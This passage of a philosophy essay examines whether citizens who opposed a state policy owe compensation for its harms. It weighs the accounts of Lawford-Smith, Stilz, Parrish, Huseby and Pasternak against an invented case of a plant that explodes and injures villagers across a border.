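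His next point is better. Miller's exception for grossly offensive decisions would excuse someone who voted against a genocide, and defied the decision, from compensating the victims. But if she also voted against a ban on jaywalking and defied it, she would have to help pay for the harm the ban does, for example when doctors reach their patients late. So the worse a decision is, the more people escape paying for it, which is odd because the victims of the worst wrongs then have the fewest people to pay them. Miller could avoid this by saying that an outrageous decision releases the minority from obeying but not from paying, but that would make his theory harsher on dissenters.

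### State employees and everyone else

Lawford-Smith (2019), in *Not in Their Name*, also concludes that ordinary citizens are not to blame for what their states do, but for a different reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* distinguishes methodological individualists, who doubt that groups can be moral agents at all, from normative individualists, who object to collective responsibility on moral grounds. Steinhoff makes the moral objection and also denies that there is any collective responsibility to share out. Lawford-Smith accepts that a state can be a group agent and do wrong, but denies that ordinary citizens are members of that group.

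Lawford-Smith's argument concerns culpability. In *Responsibility for States' Actions*, Collins and Lawford-Smith call a person or group culpable if it acts wrongly and has no excuse. A citizen who is not part of the state does not perform the state's actions, and so needs no excuse for them. Lawford-Smith therefore asks whether the citizens together could be the state. She assumes that the state must be an agent that can answer for its actions, and tests the citizenry against several accounts of what makes a group an agent.

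On the most demanding accounts, a group must be able to reach conclusions that most of its members reject and to keep its judgements consistent over time. Citizens who decide by referendum can't reliably do this. Suppose everyone agrees that the state should license a plant only if it is both needed and safe. One third of voters think it is both, one third think it is needed but unsafe, and one third think it is safe but not needed. Two thirds will vote that the plant is needed, two thirds that it is safe, and two thirds that the state should refuse the licence. A cabinet could notice the contradiction and revise one of its answers, but 50 million voters have no obvious way to do so.

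Less demanding accounts require members to share commitments. Citizens may be jointly committed to something general, such as the rule of law, but rarely to a particular policy. The weakest accounts require only that people see themselves as playing a part in a common project. Many citizens probably do, but Lawford-Smith thinks millions of people with such loose ties have too little control over what they do together to count as a moral agent.

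Lawford-Smith concludes that the state consists of the legislature, the executive, the courts and the people who work for them, which in Australia is roughly 300,000 people. All of them share culpability for the state's wrongs in proportion to their role and influence, even if they disagree with the policy. She told Carley Tonoli in the interview *Meet Dr Holly Lawford-Smith* that "the state is not the people, and (so) the people are not culpable". If the host state did wrong in licensing the plant, the minister and the senior inspectors would carry most of the blame, a clerk in a state-run post office would carry very little, and a baker who doesn't work for the state would carry none.

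Reviewers have found the line between the clerk and the baker hard to defend. Lawford-Smith counts the clerk as part of the state because he carries out its decisions in his job. But the baker also helps carry them out by paying her taxes and obeying the law. Lawford-Smith replies that the clerk chose to work for the state, while most citizens have no choice about living under one. The reviewers answer that choice may not be the right test of membership. Many people who could never leave their country still identify with it and feel ashamed of what it does. Lawford-Smith could say that their shame is a mistake, but it is at least some evidence that they see themselves as members.

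Critics also suggest that a state, like most large organisations, may have a core that makes decisions and an outer circle of members who support it. Citizens could belong to the outer circle without controlling anything. This description is plausible, but it doesn't show that people in the outer circle deserve blame for what the core decides. If the treasurer of a large trade union committed fraud, few people would blame a member who never attends meetings.

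Lawford-Smith considers whether citizens might be responsible because they elect the government or are complicit in what it does. She objects that no single voter puts a government in office, and that one person's taxes are unlikely to affect which projects go ahead. Her critics reply that many small contributions can together produce a great wrong, and that each contributor may then share responsibility for repairing it. The critics seem to be right, at least about repair. If 1,000 households each pour a little oil into a lake, it would be strange to conclude that none of them has to help clean it because no single household's oil makes a noticeable difference.

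Whether voters are part of the state may also vary from country to country. In *We the People*, Collins and Lawford-Smith disagree about how often they are. One thinks that the voters of most liberal democracies are part of the state, and the other thinks that they usually aren't. On the more inclusive view, voters are like a newspaper editor who rarely rewrites an article but whose power to do so keeps the journalists in check. On the sceptical view, voters need more direct control than that to be part of the state.

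Individualists agree that the case for including voters is stronger where officials have little discretion and where citizens argue with and listen to each other instead of just voting. They also accept that Swiss voters are part of their state, because they vote every three months and can sometimes change a decision by speaking well at a local assembly. If Swiss voters approved a dangerous plant after a long public debate, they would have helped make that decision. Voters elsewhere would have much less to do with a licence that an agency issued without telling anyone. The Swiss voters might still have an excuse if, for instance, the company had hidden the danger from them.

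### From blame to taxation

The strongest reply to the individualists is that a person can be liable without being to blame. This reply answers Lawford-Smith almost completely, because she argues that citizens are not culpable but does not claim that they should never pay. Her book discusses other grounds on which citizens might be responsible, including association, benefit, privilege and capacity. Her account does, however, rule out the simple argument that taxpayers owe the money because they are the state.

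She could hardly want state employees to pay the whole bill instead. If the host state employed a million people, they would owe an average of 4,000 each. Even if the postal clerk paid only a tenth of that, he would owe 400 for a decision he had nothing to do with.

The reply is less effective against Steinhoff because he already accepts it. He agrees that Miller's driver, who damages a car while hurrying to the hospital, may owe compensation. But the driver hit the car, and Steinhoff argues that the taxpayer did nothing comparable. Telling her that nobody blames her does not answer this objection. An answer must show either that something she did counts as a contribution to the harm or that people can owe money for harm they did not help to cause.

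Kelly takes a position between blame and liability without fault in *Reparative Justice* (2018), arguing that someone can be at fault without the full moral culpability that would make it appropriate to want her punished. An example might be an inspector who missed a crack because her agency had given her 40 plants to check. This could mean that more people should pay before the general taxpayer does, but a few overworked inspectors could not raise 4 billion, and the idea doesn't apply to a citizen who campaigned against the plant.

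Showing that citizens are not to blame does not by itself show that they should not be taxed. People pay taxes towards flood relief although they did not cause the flood. When a court sends an innocent man to prison and the state later compensates him, the money comes from taxpayers who had no part in the conviction. The payment version of the individualist principle would rule out both uses of taxes, and some libertarians would accept that. But someone who thinks these taxes are fair can't reject the charge of 80 merely because she did nothing wrong, or even nothing at all.

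She might answer that flood victims and prisoners are usually her fellow citizens, who would help pay for her losses in turn, while the villagers across the border would not. That is a reasonable point, but it shifts her objection from fault to whom she owes. It also implies that she need not help compensate a foreign tourist whom her state wrongly imprisoned, though most people would expect the state to pay.

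The way a government presents the tax can still imply that taxpayers are to blame. If it announces a special levy to atone for the nation's guilt, a taxpayer who protested against the plant can fairly object to the accusation, even if she is willing to pay. The government could avoid this by apologising for its own conduct and paying out of general revenue.

According to Collins and Lawford-Smith, philosophers disagree about whether ordinary citizens are culpable for their states' wrongs, but largely agree that citizens have some obligation to help remedy them. This obligation may not extend to harm from a lawful plant, because the state may have done nothing wrong. Those who accept the obligation also disagree about its source, which affects who has to pay and how much.

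## The argument from democratic authorisation

The political theorist Anna Stilz thinks that citizens' obligation to repair their state's wrongs has the same source as their obligation to obey its laws. In *Collective Responsibility and the State* (2011), she argues that a democracy that protects its citizens' basic rights acts with their authority even when they disagree with what it does, so they share liability for its mistakes. She calls this liability task-responsibility and distinguishes it from blame. If she is right, the taxpayers in the invented case owe the 80 because the state that licensed the plant was acting for them.

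### Mount Erebus

On 28 November 1979, an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing all 257 people on board. The airline's staff had changed the route in the aircraft's computer shortly before the flight without telling the crew. Stilz uses the crash as an example of a harm out of proportion to the individual faults that caused it. Altering a route or forgetting to pass on a message hardly seems bad enough to make one employee answer for 257 deaths, but it does seem right for the airline to answer for them.

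This gap is a liability shortfall, the part of a harm that nobody can fairly charge to any individual member of the responsible group on the proposed ground. Suppose the families claimed 100 million, and the carelessness of particular employees would justify taking 5 million from those employees. On the ground of personal fault, the shortfall is 95 million. Treating the airline as a group agent closes the gap, because the airline can pay. Its shareholders lose money, but they bought their shares knowing that the company might run up debts.

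Stilz regards the state as a group agent too, and a similar gap can arise between what the responsible officials could fairly pay and what the state owes. If the minister and the inspectors who licensed the plant could fairly pay 10 million of the residual bill, the shortfall would be 3.99 billion. But the reasoning about shareholders does not apply to citizens, most of whom never chose to join the state. Taxpayers' shares of a public debt also lack the limit that normally applies to shareholders, who risk only what they paid for their shares.

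Stilz is unwilling to excuse citizens for this reason. If they were excused, she writes, states would be "responsibility-laundering machines", doing grave harm for which nobody is liable, and citizens would have less reason to keep their governments in check. Steinhoff, in *Two Failed Accounts of Citizen Responsibility for State Action*, replies that charging people for things they are not responsible for would turn states into "scapegoating machines". Neither phrase settles whether citizens should pay. Stilz told Steinhoff that the victims' position is only a reason to look for good grounds for charging citizens, so her case depends on the grounds she finds.

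### A referee nobody chose

Stilz replaces the shareholder's consent with an idea from Thomas Hobbes and Immanuel Kant. Kant holds that everyone has an equal right to freedom, meaning independence from other people's arbitrary will. People who accept this can still disagree about what it requires. A farmer may sincerely believe that he is entitled to burn stubble on his own land, while his neighbour sincerely believes that she is entitled to clean air. If they each enforce their own view, neither is secure. They need a single public ruling, which both must accept even when they think it wrong.

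In *How Should Citizens’ Collective Liability for State Action be Grounded?*, Huseby compares the state to a sports referee. Two teams may both accept the offside rule and often disagree with the referee's offside calls, but they would be worse off without a referee.

Stilz infers that citizens have a moral reason to accept the state as the interpreter of their rights. The rights belong to the citizens, so the state acts on their behalf when it exercises those rights, and they must share responsibility for the results. For Stilz, this democratic authorisation requires only that a citizen could endorse the arrangement on calm reflection, not that anyone has agreed to it.

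The argument applies only to states that guarantee their citizens' personal inviolability, basic subsistence, and freedom of belief and expression. The state must also treat them equally in private law, which covers matters such as property, and give them a voice and a vote. A citizen of such a state is liable simply because she is a member. Marching against the plant does not release her, just as a team can't accept only the decisions that go its way.

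Dawn objects to Miller that the benefits of membership are no reason to charge her. This objection has less force against Stilz, whose argument does not require the taxpayer to have gained anything from the plant. People need a state partly to decide who may impose which risks on others, and any state that makes such decisions will sometimes make them badly.

Stilz also does not need to show that citizens are guilty. In *Are citizens responsible for global wrongs?*, Stilz (2023) doubts that it makes much sense to call citizens collectively culpable, and prefers to ask what each individual contributed to the wrong. This is consistent with her earlier argument, which was about who should repair the harm.

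### Guardians and wards

Stilz compares the state to a guardian who acts for a ward, such as a child too young to manage her own property. The ward did not choose the guardian, yet the decisions the guardian makes on her behalf bind her, even when they are bad. If the guardian sells the ward's house for too little, the ward bears the loss. But if the guardian runs up debts gambling for her own amusement, she is not acting for the ward, and the ward is not liable for those debts. Similarly, Stilz thinks that citizens are not liable for state acts that could not possibly count as an interpretation of their rights.

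The loss from selling the house falls only on the ward, however, while the plant injured other people. A closer comparison would be a guardian who puts off repairing a wall on the ward's land to save the ward money. If the wall falls on a passer-by, it seems fair for some of the compensation to come out of the ward's estate, even if the ward is six years old. This supports Stilz, since the child neither chose the guardian nor made the decision. But few people would want the child to still be paying the debt from her wages thirty years later, so the example supports a limited charge better than an unlimited one.

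Stilz also exempts citizens whose own rights the state denied. Before the civil rights laws of the 1960s, many black Americans could not vote and had an inferior legal status. On her view, they were victims of state policy rather than its authors, so they owed nothing for what the state did. In the invented case, an ethnic minority that the host state had barred from voting would not owe any of the 80, even if its members used the same roads and hospitals as everyone else.

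### The citizen as principal

*Collective Responsibility and the State* (2009), by the political theorist John Parrish, appeared two years before Stilz's article of the same title and reaches a similar conclusion from people's practical needs. Parrish builds on George Klosko's theory that people need collective defence, law enforcement, economic coordination and basic social services to live reasonably comfortable lives. Only a state can supply these, so anyone who needs them may count as authorising it. The citizen is then like a principal, someone who appoints an agent to act for her, and she has at least a provisional duty to answer for what the agent does.

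In Parrish's view, citizens give their state general authority instead of approving each decision, and they take on the risks that come with the kind of state they need. For example, citizens who need protection need an army, and a government with an army may use it badly. One could say the same about industry. People who want electricity and medicines need officials who can license dangerous plants, and some of those officials' decisions will turn out badly.

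Parrish holds opponents of a policy liable, but for less than its supporters. Suppose that 26 million taxpayers supported the plant and 24 million opposed it, and that opponents owe half as much as supporters. Supporters would then pay about 105 each and opponents about 53. The lower charge for opponents seems fair, but authorisation doesn't explain it, because both groups need the state equally and so authorise it equally. Supporters presumably owe the extra 52 for having backed a bad decision. Huseby would go further and, as far as practicable, charge citizens who share moral responsibility before any others.

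On Parrish's account, someone abroad who cheered for a similar policy owes nothing if her own state never adopted it. A citizen can escape liability completely only by permanently cutting all ties with the state, so the man who emigrated twenty years ago but kept his passport may still owe something. The foreign nurse is a harder case because she relies on the host state's police and hospitals, which makes her a principal on Parrish's reasoning, but if she has no vote, the state does not meet Stilz's conditions in relation to her.

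### The invasion of Iraq

Stilz and Parrish both test their theories on the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Stilz considers the war aggressive and probably illegal, and Parrish considers it illegal and unjust. Both conclude that American citizens, including those who opposed the war, owe a share of the compensation due to Iraqis.

Stilz anticipates the objection that a state waging an unjust war acts outside its mandate, because citizens have no right to wage such a war and so the state can't be exercising their rights. She replies that people need the state to judge what their rights allow, since their own attempts to do so would be self-defeating, and that anyone who needs a judge must accept some wrong judgements. On her view, if a government reasonably concludes that a hostile regime threatens its people with weapons of mass destruction, and goes to war, its citizens are liable even if the conclusion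 was gravely mistaken.

Begby (2012), in *Collective Responsibility for Unjust Wars*, accepts that this argument could work in theory, but only for acts that are "unjustified but excusable". Begby denies that the invasion of Iraq was such an act, and doubts that any war in recorded history was.

Huseby doubts that a mandate extends as far as Stilz and Parrish want. In his example, he hires an investor to manage his money, and he keeps the gains and bears the losses from the shares she picks. But if she trades on inside information without his knowledge, he is not liable merely because he hired her. Otherwise hiring an agent would be so risky that few people would do it, and well-meaning clients would pay for the schemes of dishonest agents. He would be liable if he had told her to break the law, and he similarly thinks that citizens who approve ethnic cleansing in a referendum are liable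 for it.

Parrish claims that citizens give the state a general power, but a general power can still have limits, so this does not answer the objection. The fact that citizens need a state does not answer it either. Huseby agrees that a minimally acceptable state is better than none, but adds that people would rather have a decent state, one that sincerely tries to follow international law and the principles of just war. If preferring some state to none shows that citizens authorise it, preferring a decent one should limit what they authorise.

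People do sometimes pay for acts they forbade. The owner of the plumbing firm would probably still owe the customer for the ceiling if her employee had ignored her instructions about turning off the water. But her role as his employer explains that better than any authority she gave him. Someone could look for a similar role that citizens play, but that would be a different argument from authorisation, and Huseby's point would stand.

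His objection is awkward for a theory meant to close the shortfall, because the more dishonest a government is, the less plausible it is that it acts for its citizens, and the fewer people there are to compensate its victims. Huseby finds the same problem in a domestic case. If white Americans authorised the state that denied black Americans the vote, the theory has a strangely low standard for legitimacy. If they didn't, they owed nothing as citizens to the people it oppressed. Huseby thinks the theory is more consistent if it accepts that they didn't authorise it.

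The problem also affects victims abroad. If the host state treated its minority so badly that it lost its authority over everyone, no taxpayer would owe the injured villagers anything on the basis of democratic authorisation. The villagers would then go without 4 billion in compensation because the state had also wronged its minority.

Huseby holds that the possibility of victims going uncompensated motivates the authorisation theory but does not support it. He treats this possibility as a reason in its own right and adds a fallback rule, based mainly on citizens' ability to pay, for cases in which the state exceeds its mandate.

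### The unwanted protection agency

Steinhoff rejects an earlier step in the theory, that needing a service amounts to authorising whoever provides it. He compares a citizen with someone who hires a lawyer. The client actually gives the lawyer power to sign documents for him, and so may have to stand by the lawyer's signature. Stilz replaces this actual authorisation with consent that a person would give on reflection.

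Steinhoff objects by imagining a Philosopher's Protection Agency that enrols him against his will and charges him a fee. It protects him better than his state does, and he would be dead without it. One day the agency reasonably but wrongly concludes that his neighbour has bought a gun to kill him, and takes the gun away. If the neighbour asked him for compensation, Steinhoff could surely reply that he had never authorised the agency, even though it had acted in his interest.

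Steinhoff argues that adding elections doesn't help. A restaurant owner who could vote on which gangster ran the local protection racket would only be choosing the lesser evil, and wouldn't authorise the extortion by doing so. This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks that voting is a form of consent. Stilz, however, treats the vote as one of the things a state must provide before its decisions can bind people who disagree with them, and the gangster, elected or not, doesn't offer the restaurant owner equal rights.

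Steinhoff challenges Stilz to explain how states differ from his agency. Stilz could answer from her own argument that citizens need a single public interpreter to settle disputes between them. The agency takes the philosopher's side against a neighbour who has no standing in it, whereas a legitimate state would hear both.

This answer works only inside the state. The villagers across the border have no vote in the host state, and it is not an impartial judge of disputes between them and its citizens. To them it is more like the agency. Stilz told Steinhoff that citizens also have a duty to respect other people's freedom, which they can best fulfil under a common system of law. Steinhoff asks why citizens should then count as having authorised an act that serves insiders but harms outsiders. He adds that membership of a liberal democracy may not even improve a person's record towards foreigners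 if the democracy often treats foreigners unjustly.

Stilz could reply that citizens may be liable precisely because the villagers are not bound by the host state's judgements. Suppose two landowners disagree about a boundary, and one builds a barn where her surveyor says she may. If the surveyor was wrong, the other landowner can demand that she move the barn, even if she relied on the surveyor in good faith. The other landowner never agreed to accept the surveyor's opinion. But the builder hired the surveyor and wanted the barn, so the comparison supports charging taxpayers only if they already count as having authorised the state, which it doesn't show.

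Steinhoff also argues that the theory is redundant. Stilz holds that citizens of a legitimate democracy must obey its laws. They must therefore pay a levy of 80 if parliament passes one, whether or not their state harmed anyone, and must not pay the villagers if parliament forbids it. Shared liability would make a difference only where the state let citizens decide whether to pay.

Stilz replied that without a compensation scheme, citizens would have a duty to campaign for one, or perhaps to pay on their own initiative. This seems right as far as it goes, but a person can have a duty to pay an unfair tax. A taxpayer who asks why she owes the 80 wants to know whether the levy is fair, and so does a member of parliament who has yet to vote on it. It is less clear what Stilz should say if parliament decides the villagers have no claim. Citizens who must accept the state's judgement about their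 rights might seem bound to accept that decision too, though the state would be judging its own case.

### A mistaken licence

Licensing a dangerous plant fits the idea of a mandate much better than invading a country does. Whether a factory may operate, and how near to other people's homes, is the kind of dispute between neighbours that Stilz thinks people need a state to settle. Like Huseby's investor when she is doing her job, a licensing agency weighs likely gains against possible losses with imperfect information.

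Begby's restriction also matters less here. Wrong but excusable wars may be rare or unknown, but a wrong but excusable licence is easy to imagine. Inspectors might rely on the best available earthquake records and approve a plant that could survive any tremor from the past 300 years, only for a stronger one to destroy it. Huseby himself suggests that citizens might still be liable for unjust or illegal acts that their state commits in complete good faith.

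If parliament knew that the yearly chance of an accident was 1 per cent and reasonably thought the risk worth taking, the explosion doesn't show that granting the licence was a mistake. Similarly, an investment manager can choose shares sensibly and still see their price fall, and her client bears the loss. Authorisation can therefore make citizens liable for the cost of bad luck that follows a sensible decision, provided that the state owes the victims compensation.

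A difficulty arises when the state owes compensation because it broke international law, for example by failing to inspect the plant. If breaking the law always took a state outside its mandate, its citizens would stop being liable just when its debt was clearest. Huseby's description of a decent state suggests a solution, because he requires only that it sincerely try to comply. An agency that inspects a plant every two years, honestly believing this to be enough, may break the law while still acting for the public.

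Obedience is also less of a problem here than in war. *Fighting Unjust Wars* asks whether people must follow a legitimate authority's mistaken orders when the victims are outsiders. Its clearest case is an order, given in good faith, to fight a war that is in fact unjust. Because Stilz ties liability to the duty to obey, a citizen who may refuse to fight might also not have to pay. When the state licenses a plant, nobody orders the taxpayer to do anything to the villagers, and she only has to put up with a decision she dislikes.

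Other licences look more like the guardian's trip to the casino. If the company bribed the minister to ignore a cracked reactor vessel, the minister was serving himself, and the argument from authorisation gives the villagers no claim on the taxpayers. The same may be true if the government put the plant on the border so that any leak would blow abroad, because citizens have no right to make themselves safer by passing the danger to strangers. Villagers near a corruptly regulated plant might therefore collect only what the minister could pay, rather than the whole 4 billion they could collect if the plant had been honestly regulated.

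Huseby excuses the investor's client only if the client took the necessary precautions. Citizens might similarly lose their excuse if they kept re-electing a government despite years of newspaper reports of bribery at its licensing agency. But a single voter can't dismiss a minister the way a client can dismiss his investor, so those who voted for a clean-up and lost took about the only precaution open to them.

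## The argument from taking part in the state

Stilz holds citizens liable because they need a state to interpret their rights, whereas Pasternak thinks they are liable because of something they do. *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* treats citizenship as a huge collective action in which people pay taxes, vote and obey the law, which enables the state to make and carry out decisions. The state's policies are then partly theirs, and they ought to help repair the damage when those policies wrong someone. If this is right, a taxpayer is mistaken to say that she did nothing, though her contribution is not shameful.

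### Doing one's part

Pasternak builds on *Complicity* (2000), in which the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people can be responsible for what they do together even if no single contribution made a difference. One of Pasternak's examples is the bomber crews who destroyed Dresden in the Second World War. The city would have burned even if any one crew had stayed at home, so if responsibility depended only on the difference each crew made, nobody might be responsible. But each crew intended to do its part in the raid. Kutz calls an intention to do one's part in what a group does together a participatory intention.

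Someone can have a participatory intention without liking the group's goal. Schwenkenbecher (2024), in *Comments on Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, mentions Pasternak's case of a pacifist scientist whose laboratory the defence ministry funds. Suppose she took the job because the physics interested her, but she keeps producing results that she knows will help the armed forces. Pasternak counts her as an "inclusive author" of the state's military actions, someone who can truthfully say "we did this" even if she can't say "I did this".

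In *Who should pay for a state's wrongdoings?*, Pasternak says people commonly think that those who contribute to a shared project deserve a share of what it produces. She argues that they also share the duty to put right any wrong they do together.

### The two conditions

Pasternak calls people intentional citizens if they meet two conditions. First, they knowingly take part in the state, meaning they intend to do their part in its work or at least realise that what they do helps it to act. Second, their participation is genuine, meaning they do not take part solely because refusing would be burdensome.

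The second condition matters because refusing to take part in a state usually has severe consequences. A taxpayer who stops paying may go to prison. As Collins explains, Pasternak asks whether the taxpayer would still take part if the consequences of refusing were less severe. A woman who grumbles about her taxes but would keep paying if nobody checked is a genuine participant, but her brother is not if he would move abroad as soon as any other country admitted him.

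A person who can't leave may therefore still be an intentional citizen. John Locke described a man who wakes in a locked room with a friend he has longed to see, and stays willingly although he couldn't get out. Pasternak's own comparison is with families and religions, which most people don't choose but many feel they belong to and owe something to.

Even when citizens meet both conditions, Pasternak would rather charge the people to blame. West Germany, for example, could have compensated the Nazi regime's victims with money confiscated from former party members instead of general taxation. She thinks this is rarely practical, because the guilty seldom have enough money and finding them takes time and resources. Singling them out also gives them a reason to defend themselves instead of listening to the victims. Her second choice is an equal charge on all intentional citizens.

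According to І. Н.'s (2026) Belarusian-language review of the book, Solmu Anttila complains that Pasternak doesn't say when the cost of tracing blame becomes too high. In the invented case, an inquiry costing 20 million would clearly be worth holding if it could recover 300 million from the officials who licensed the plant. If it took ten years and recovered 30 million, the villagers would probably prefer the state to pay them first.

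### Does acting together mean accepting a gamble?

To explain why taking part makes citizens liable for decisions they opposed, Pasternak compares acting to placing a bet. People enjoy the lucky results of what they do and bear the unlucky ones, even when they are not to blame. When they act with others, they also give up full control over what those others do. She argues that by joining in, they commit themselves to accepting a share of the results, good or bad.

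Collins objects that people usually have no control over others to give up, and that they act together to influence something they otherwise couldn't. On this view, cooperating improves the odds of a gamble that everyone already faces. Collins concludes that Pasternak needs a further argument for charging people equally when officials escape citizens' control and do wrong.

Both descriptions can be true of the same project. Suppose ten farmers build a dam that none of them could afford alone and hire a keeper to work the gates. The dam gives them control over their water supply, but it also endangers the village below. If the keeper leaves a gate open and floods the village, it seems fair for all ten to pay. Their reason for cooperating doesn't release them from responsibility for the risks they created for other people. But each farmer could have refused to take part, whereas a taxpayer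 never had the chance to decide whether there should be a state, so the comparison with a bet is much weaker in her case.

The gamble doesn't explain equal shares either. Anttila argues that intentional citizenship comes in degrees. An army officer who has given her working life to the state takes part in it more fully than a man who votes once a decade. If participation makes them liable, she should presumably owe more. Pasternak can reply that no tax office could measure participation, but then equal shares are a convenient way to divide the bill, as they were for Miller's rioters, and don't reflect how much each person took part.

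### Spain in 2003

In 2003 the Spanish government joined the United States and Britain in the war against Iraq, although polls showed that more than 90 per cent of Spaniards rejected the decision. Many protested vehemently. Schwenkenbecher points out that Pasternak's theory would still permit charging them for compensation, on top of what they had already paid for the war. Someone who had voted for the opposition, marched every week and broken the law in protest could still be liable, provided she generally obeyed the law and recognised that this helped to maintain the state.

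Pasternak argues that citizens take part in a project broader than any one policy. Everyone knows that a state sets its own goals and that some citizens will dislike them. A protester who wants her government to change a policy normally still wants Spain to have a government that can decide such things. Schwenkenbecher sees the theory's explanation of why opponents can't easily opt out as a strength, though she expects many people to find the result unfair.

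Charging only the tenth who supported the war would not obviously have been fairer. Each supporter's share would have been ten times as large, although most had no more influence over the decision than their neighbours did.

Steinhoff objects that Pasternak confuses belonging to a group with taking part in each of its acts. He is criticizing Pasternak's earlier article, *Limiting States' Corporate Responsibility* (2012), but the objection applies to the book too. A willing member of a battalion takes no part in a war crime it commits while he is on leave. Similarly, if eleven jurors vote to acquit a serial killer and the law releases defendants whose juries can't agree, the one juror who voted to convict takes no part in freeing him. Steinhoff thinks it implausible that this juror would owe anything to the family of the killer's next victim.

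Pasternak could add that the soldier is a mechanic who serviced the battalion's trucks before he went on leave, knowing that it would use them on missions he couldn't predict. It would then seem less strange to ask him to contribute to a fund for the victims, but that is because the trucks he serviced carried the troops to the village. Kutz's theory was supposed to work without any such causal link.

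In another of Steinhoff's examples, a multinational corporation that owns a private army lets anyone in the world join and elect its chief executive. Two women in Sudan join to vote for the least bad candidate. He wins and sends the army into Liberia. Steinhoff says the women are obviously not authors of the invasion, although they meet all of Pasternak's conditions.

A defender of Pasternak might answer that the women neither work for the corporation nor give it money, so they do almost nothing to keep it running, whereas Spanish citizens funded their state through taxes. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes taxes more important than votes. That is awkward for a theory about willing participation, because people have little choice about paying taxes, while the things they do most freely, such as voting and marching, are often attempts to stop the state from acting.

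Some critics add that people can take part conditionally. A Spaniard might have sincerely supported her state as long as it started no wars, and felt that it was no longer hers when it joined the invasion. Pasternak would presumably still count her as an author of the decision, because she was a willing participant when the government made it. It seems odd to use her efforts to prevent the war as evidence that she took part in it. Her taxes and general obedience are better evidence, but they were the hardest parts of her citizenship to withhold.

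### Habit, secrecy and crime

Many people rarely think about the state. They pay their taxes because their employer deducts them, and they don't shoplift because stealing is wrong or because they would be embarrassed to be caught. Schwenkenbecher doubts whether such people meet the first condition. Kutz requires participants to be aware, on reflection, of how their part contributes to what the group does, while Pasternak says they need not be continuously aware of it. Schwenkenbecher can't tell how much awareness is enough.

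One way to settle this would be to consider what people would say if asked. A driver who changes gear without thinking still knows what the gear stick is for. Most employees would likewise agree that their taxes help the government to act. But a person can refrain from shoplifting without seeing this as a contribution to anything the state does.

Deception can also defeat the first condition. Pasternak thinks that citizens remain authors of policies they don't know about if the policies fall within the state's general project, as secret intelligence work usually does. Secrets about such policies are "shallow". A "deep" secret conceals something that citizens would not recognise as part of that project. If the host state's licensing agency kept the floor plans confidential to protect the plant from sabotage, the secret would be shallow. If ministers hid a deal that let the company leave out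 a safety system, the secret would probably be deep, and the taxpayers would not owe the 80 on this ground.

Schwenkenbecher is more worried about people who deceive themselves. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some citizens of Western democracies came to believe that their governments had invented the disease or were using it to seize power. If these people feel the state is an alien force, Pasternak's theory seems to excuse them, however much evidence they ignored. It might also excuse terrorists such as the mostly middle-class members of West Germany's Red Army Faction, who were deeply alienated from their state without belonging to an oppressed group. Schwenkenbecher suggests that alienation should count only if people have taken reasonable care over the beliefs behind it.

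That requirement wouldn't help with professional criminals, who may understand the state perfectly well. A mafia boss relies on the state's roads, courts and banks but has no intention of contributing to it, and he obeys the law only to hide his crimes. He therefore isn't an intentional citizen and owes nothing, even though the honest people he robs owe the 80. In practice a tax office would still charge him, but Pasternak's theory is meant to explain who owes the money, so she would need another reason for charging him.

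### What the surveys can show

Whether participation is genuine depends on what people think and feel, so Pasternak uses surveys of, for example, how attached people are to their country. She infers from the answers that intentional citizenship is extremely common in democracies.

Other surveys find strong national feeling. Fetterolf, Fagan and Gubbala (2023), in *Connectedness to community, country and the world*, found that most people across 24 countries feel closer to others in their own country and local community than to people all over the world. The World Values Survey includes a question on whether people see themselves as citizens of their nation. PsyPost's *People who embrace national and global identities report higher life satisfaction* describes a study of 100,650 respondents in 69 nations, using the survey's 2005–2009 and 2010–2016 rounds.

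People can feel close to their compatriots without willingly taking part in the state. A dissident may feel very close to other people in her country because they all suffer under the same government. Collins notes that people who want to leave their country may still report a strong attachment to it, because they accept the attachment as their fate. Anttila adds that an emotional tie doesn't show that people understand and accept the duties that might come with it.

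A better survey might ask people whether they would stay if an equally prosperous country offered them citizenship and paid for the move. But someone might say yes to stay near her mother and friends, without wishing to support the state. Some critics conclude that how a state treats people matters more than how they feel about it. Otherwise, a woman who is content with the state even though it bars her from voting could owe the 80, while a rich man who enjoys every privilege but resents paying for it would not.

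National figures also don't show the views of small groups. The later round of the World Values Survey included only 150 people in Morocco, so a minority making up 4 per cent of the population would supply about six of them, too few to show what the minority thinks. Even if 90 per cent of the host state's taxpayers were intentional citizens, 5 million would not be.

Pasternak accepts that some of the citizens who don't take part in the state willingly belong to recognisable groups. These include national minorities, such as many Scots, Catalans and Québécois, and oppressed minorities, such as African Americans. Collins adds Indigenous Australians and Māori. By Pasternak's own reasoning, charging all citizens equally infringes the rights of those who don't take part willingly, but she thinks the infringement can be justified. Collins is less confident that anyone could justify it to people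 whom the state itself alienated, sometimes by force.

Excusing a small minority might not cost the others much, but it would be hard to work out whom to excuse. A tax office that excused anyone who claimed to feel alienated would soon receive many claims, and excusing everyone in a particular region would also excuse people who were happy with the state.

### Citizens of undemocratic states

Surveys are least useful in dictatorships. In one survey, 100 per cent of Qatari respondents said that they saw themselves as part of their country, but Pasternak doubts that this reflects intentional citizenship. She thinks an undemocratic state could justify charging its citizens equally on this ground only if many of them took part in its political life, repression was low and people had good access to information.

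Her main example of a state that failed this test is Iraq in 1990, when it invaded Kuwait. Pasternak acknowledges that most Iraqis took part in their state in some way, such as by serving in the army, going to rallies or informing on dissidents. But the regime subjected them to extreme propaganda and repression, so they had little chance to consider whether they wanted to belong to the state and every reason to feel they had no choice. Pasternak thinks it was unjust to make ordinary Iraqis bear the cost of compensating Kuwait.

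Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the year after Pasternak's book appeared, and Belarus let Russian troops attack from its territory. І. Н. argues that Pasternak's conditions in effect rule out reparation claims against both states as they are now, and expects many Eastern European intellectuals to dislike this conclusion. It is easy to accept in the case of a Belarusian who marched against her government in 2020 and then saw the police arrest her friends, but harder in the case of a man in Moscow who was proud of the invasion and would have supported it without any pressure.

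Pasternak could say that propaganda produced the man's pride. Schwenkenbecher doubts that regimes often deceive people completely, and points out that Soviet citizens knew about Stalin's labour camps, because terror works only if people know enough to be afraid. Someone who knows what his state is doing may still be too frightened to resist, and that fear is a good excuse for the Belarusian protester if she later keeps quiet. It doesn't excuse a man who was never frightened because he agreed with the government. But Pasternak's view, like Miller's like-minded group model, faces the difficulty that outsiders can't easily tell whose support is sincere. Collins wonders whether outsiders should ever declare that the people of an undemocratic state are all willing participants.

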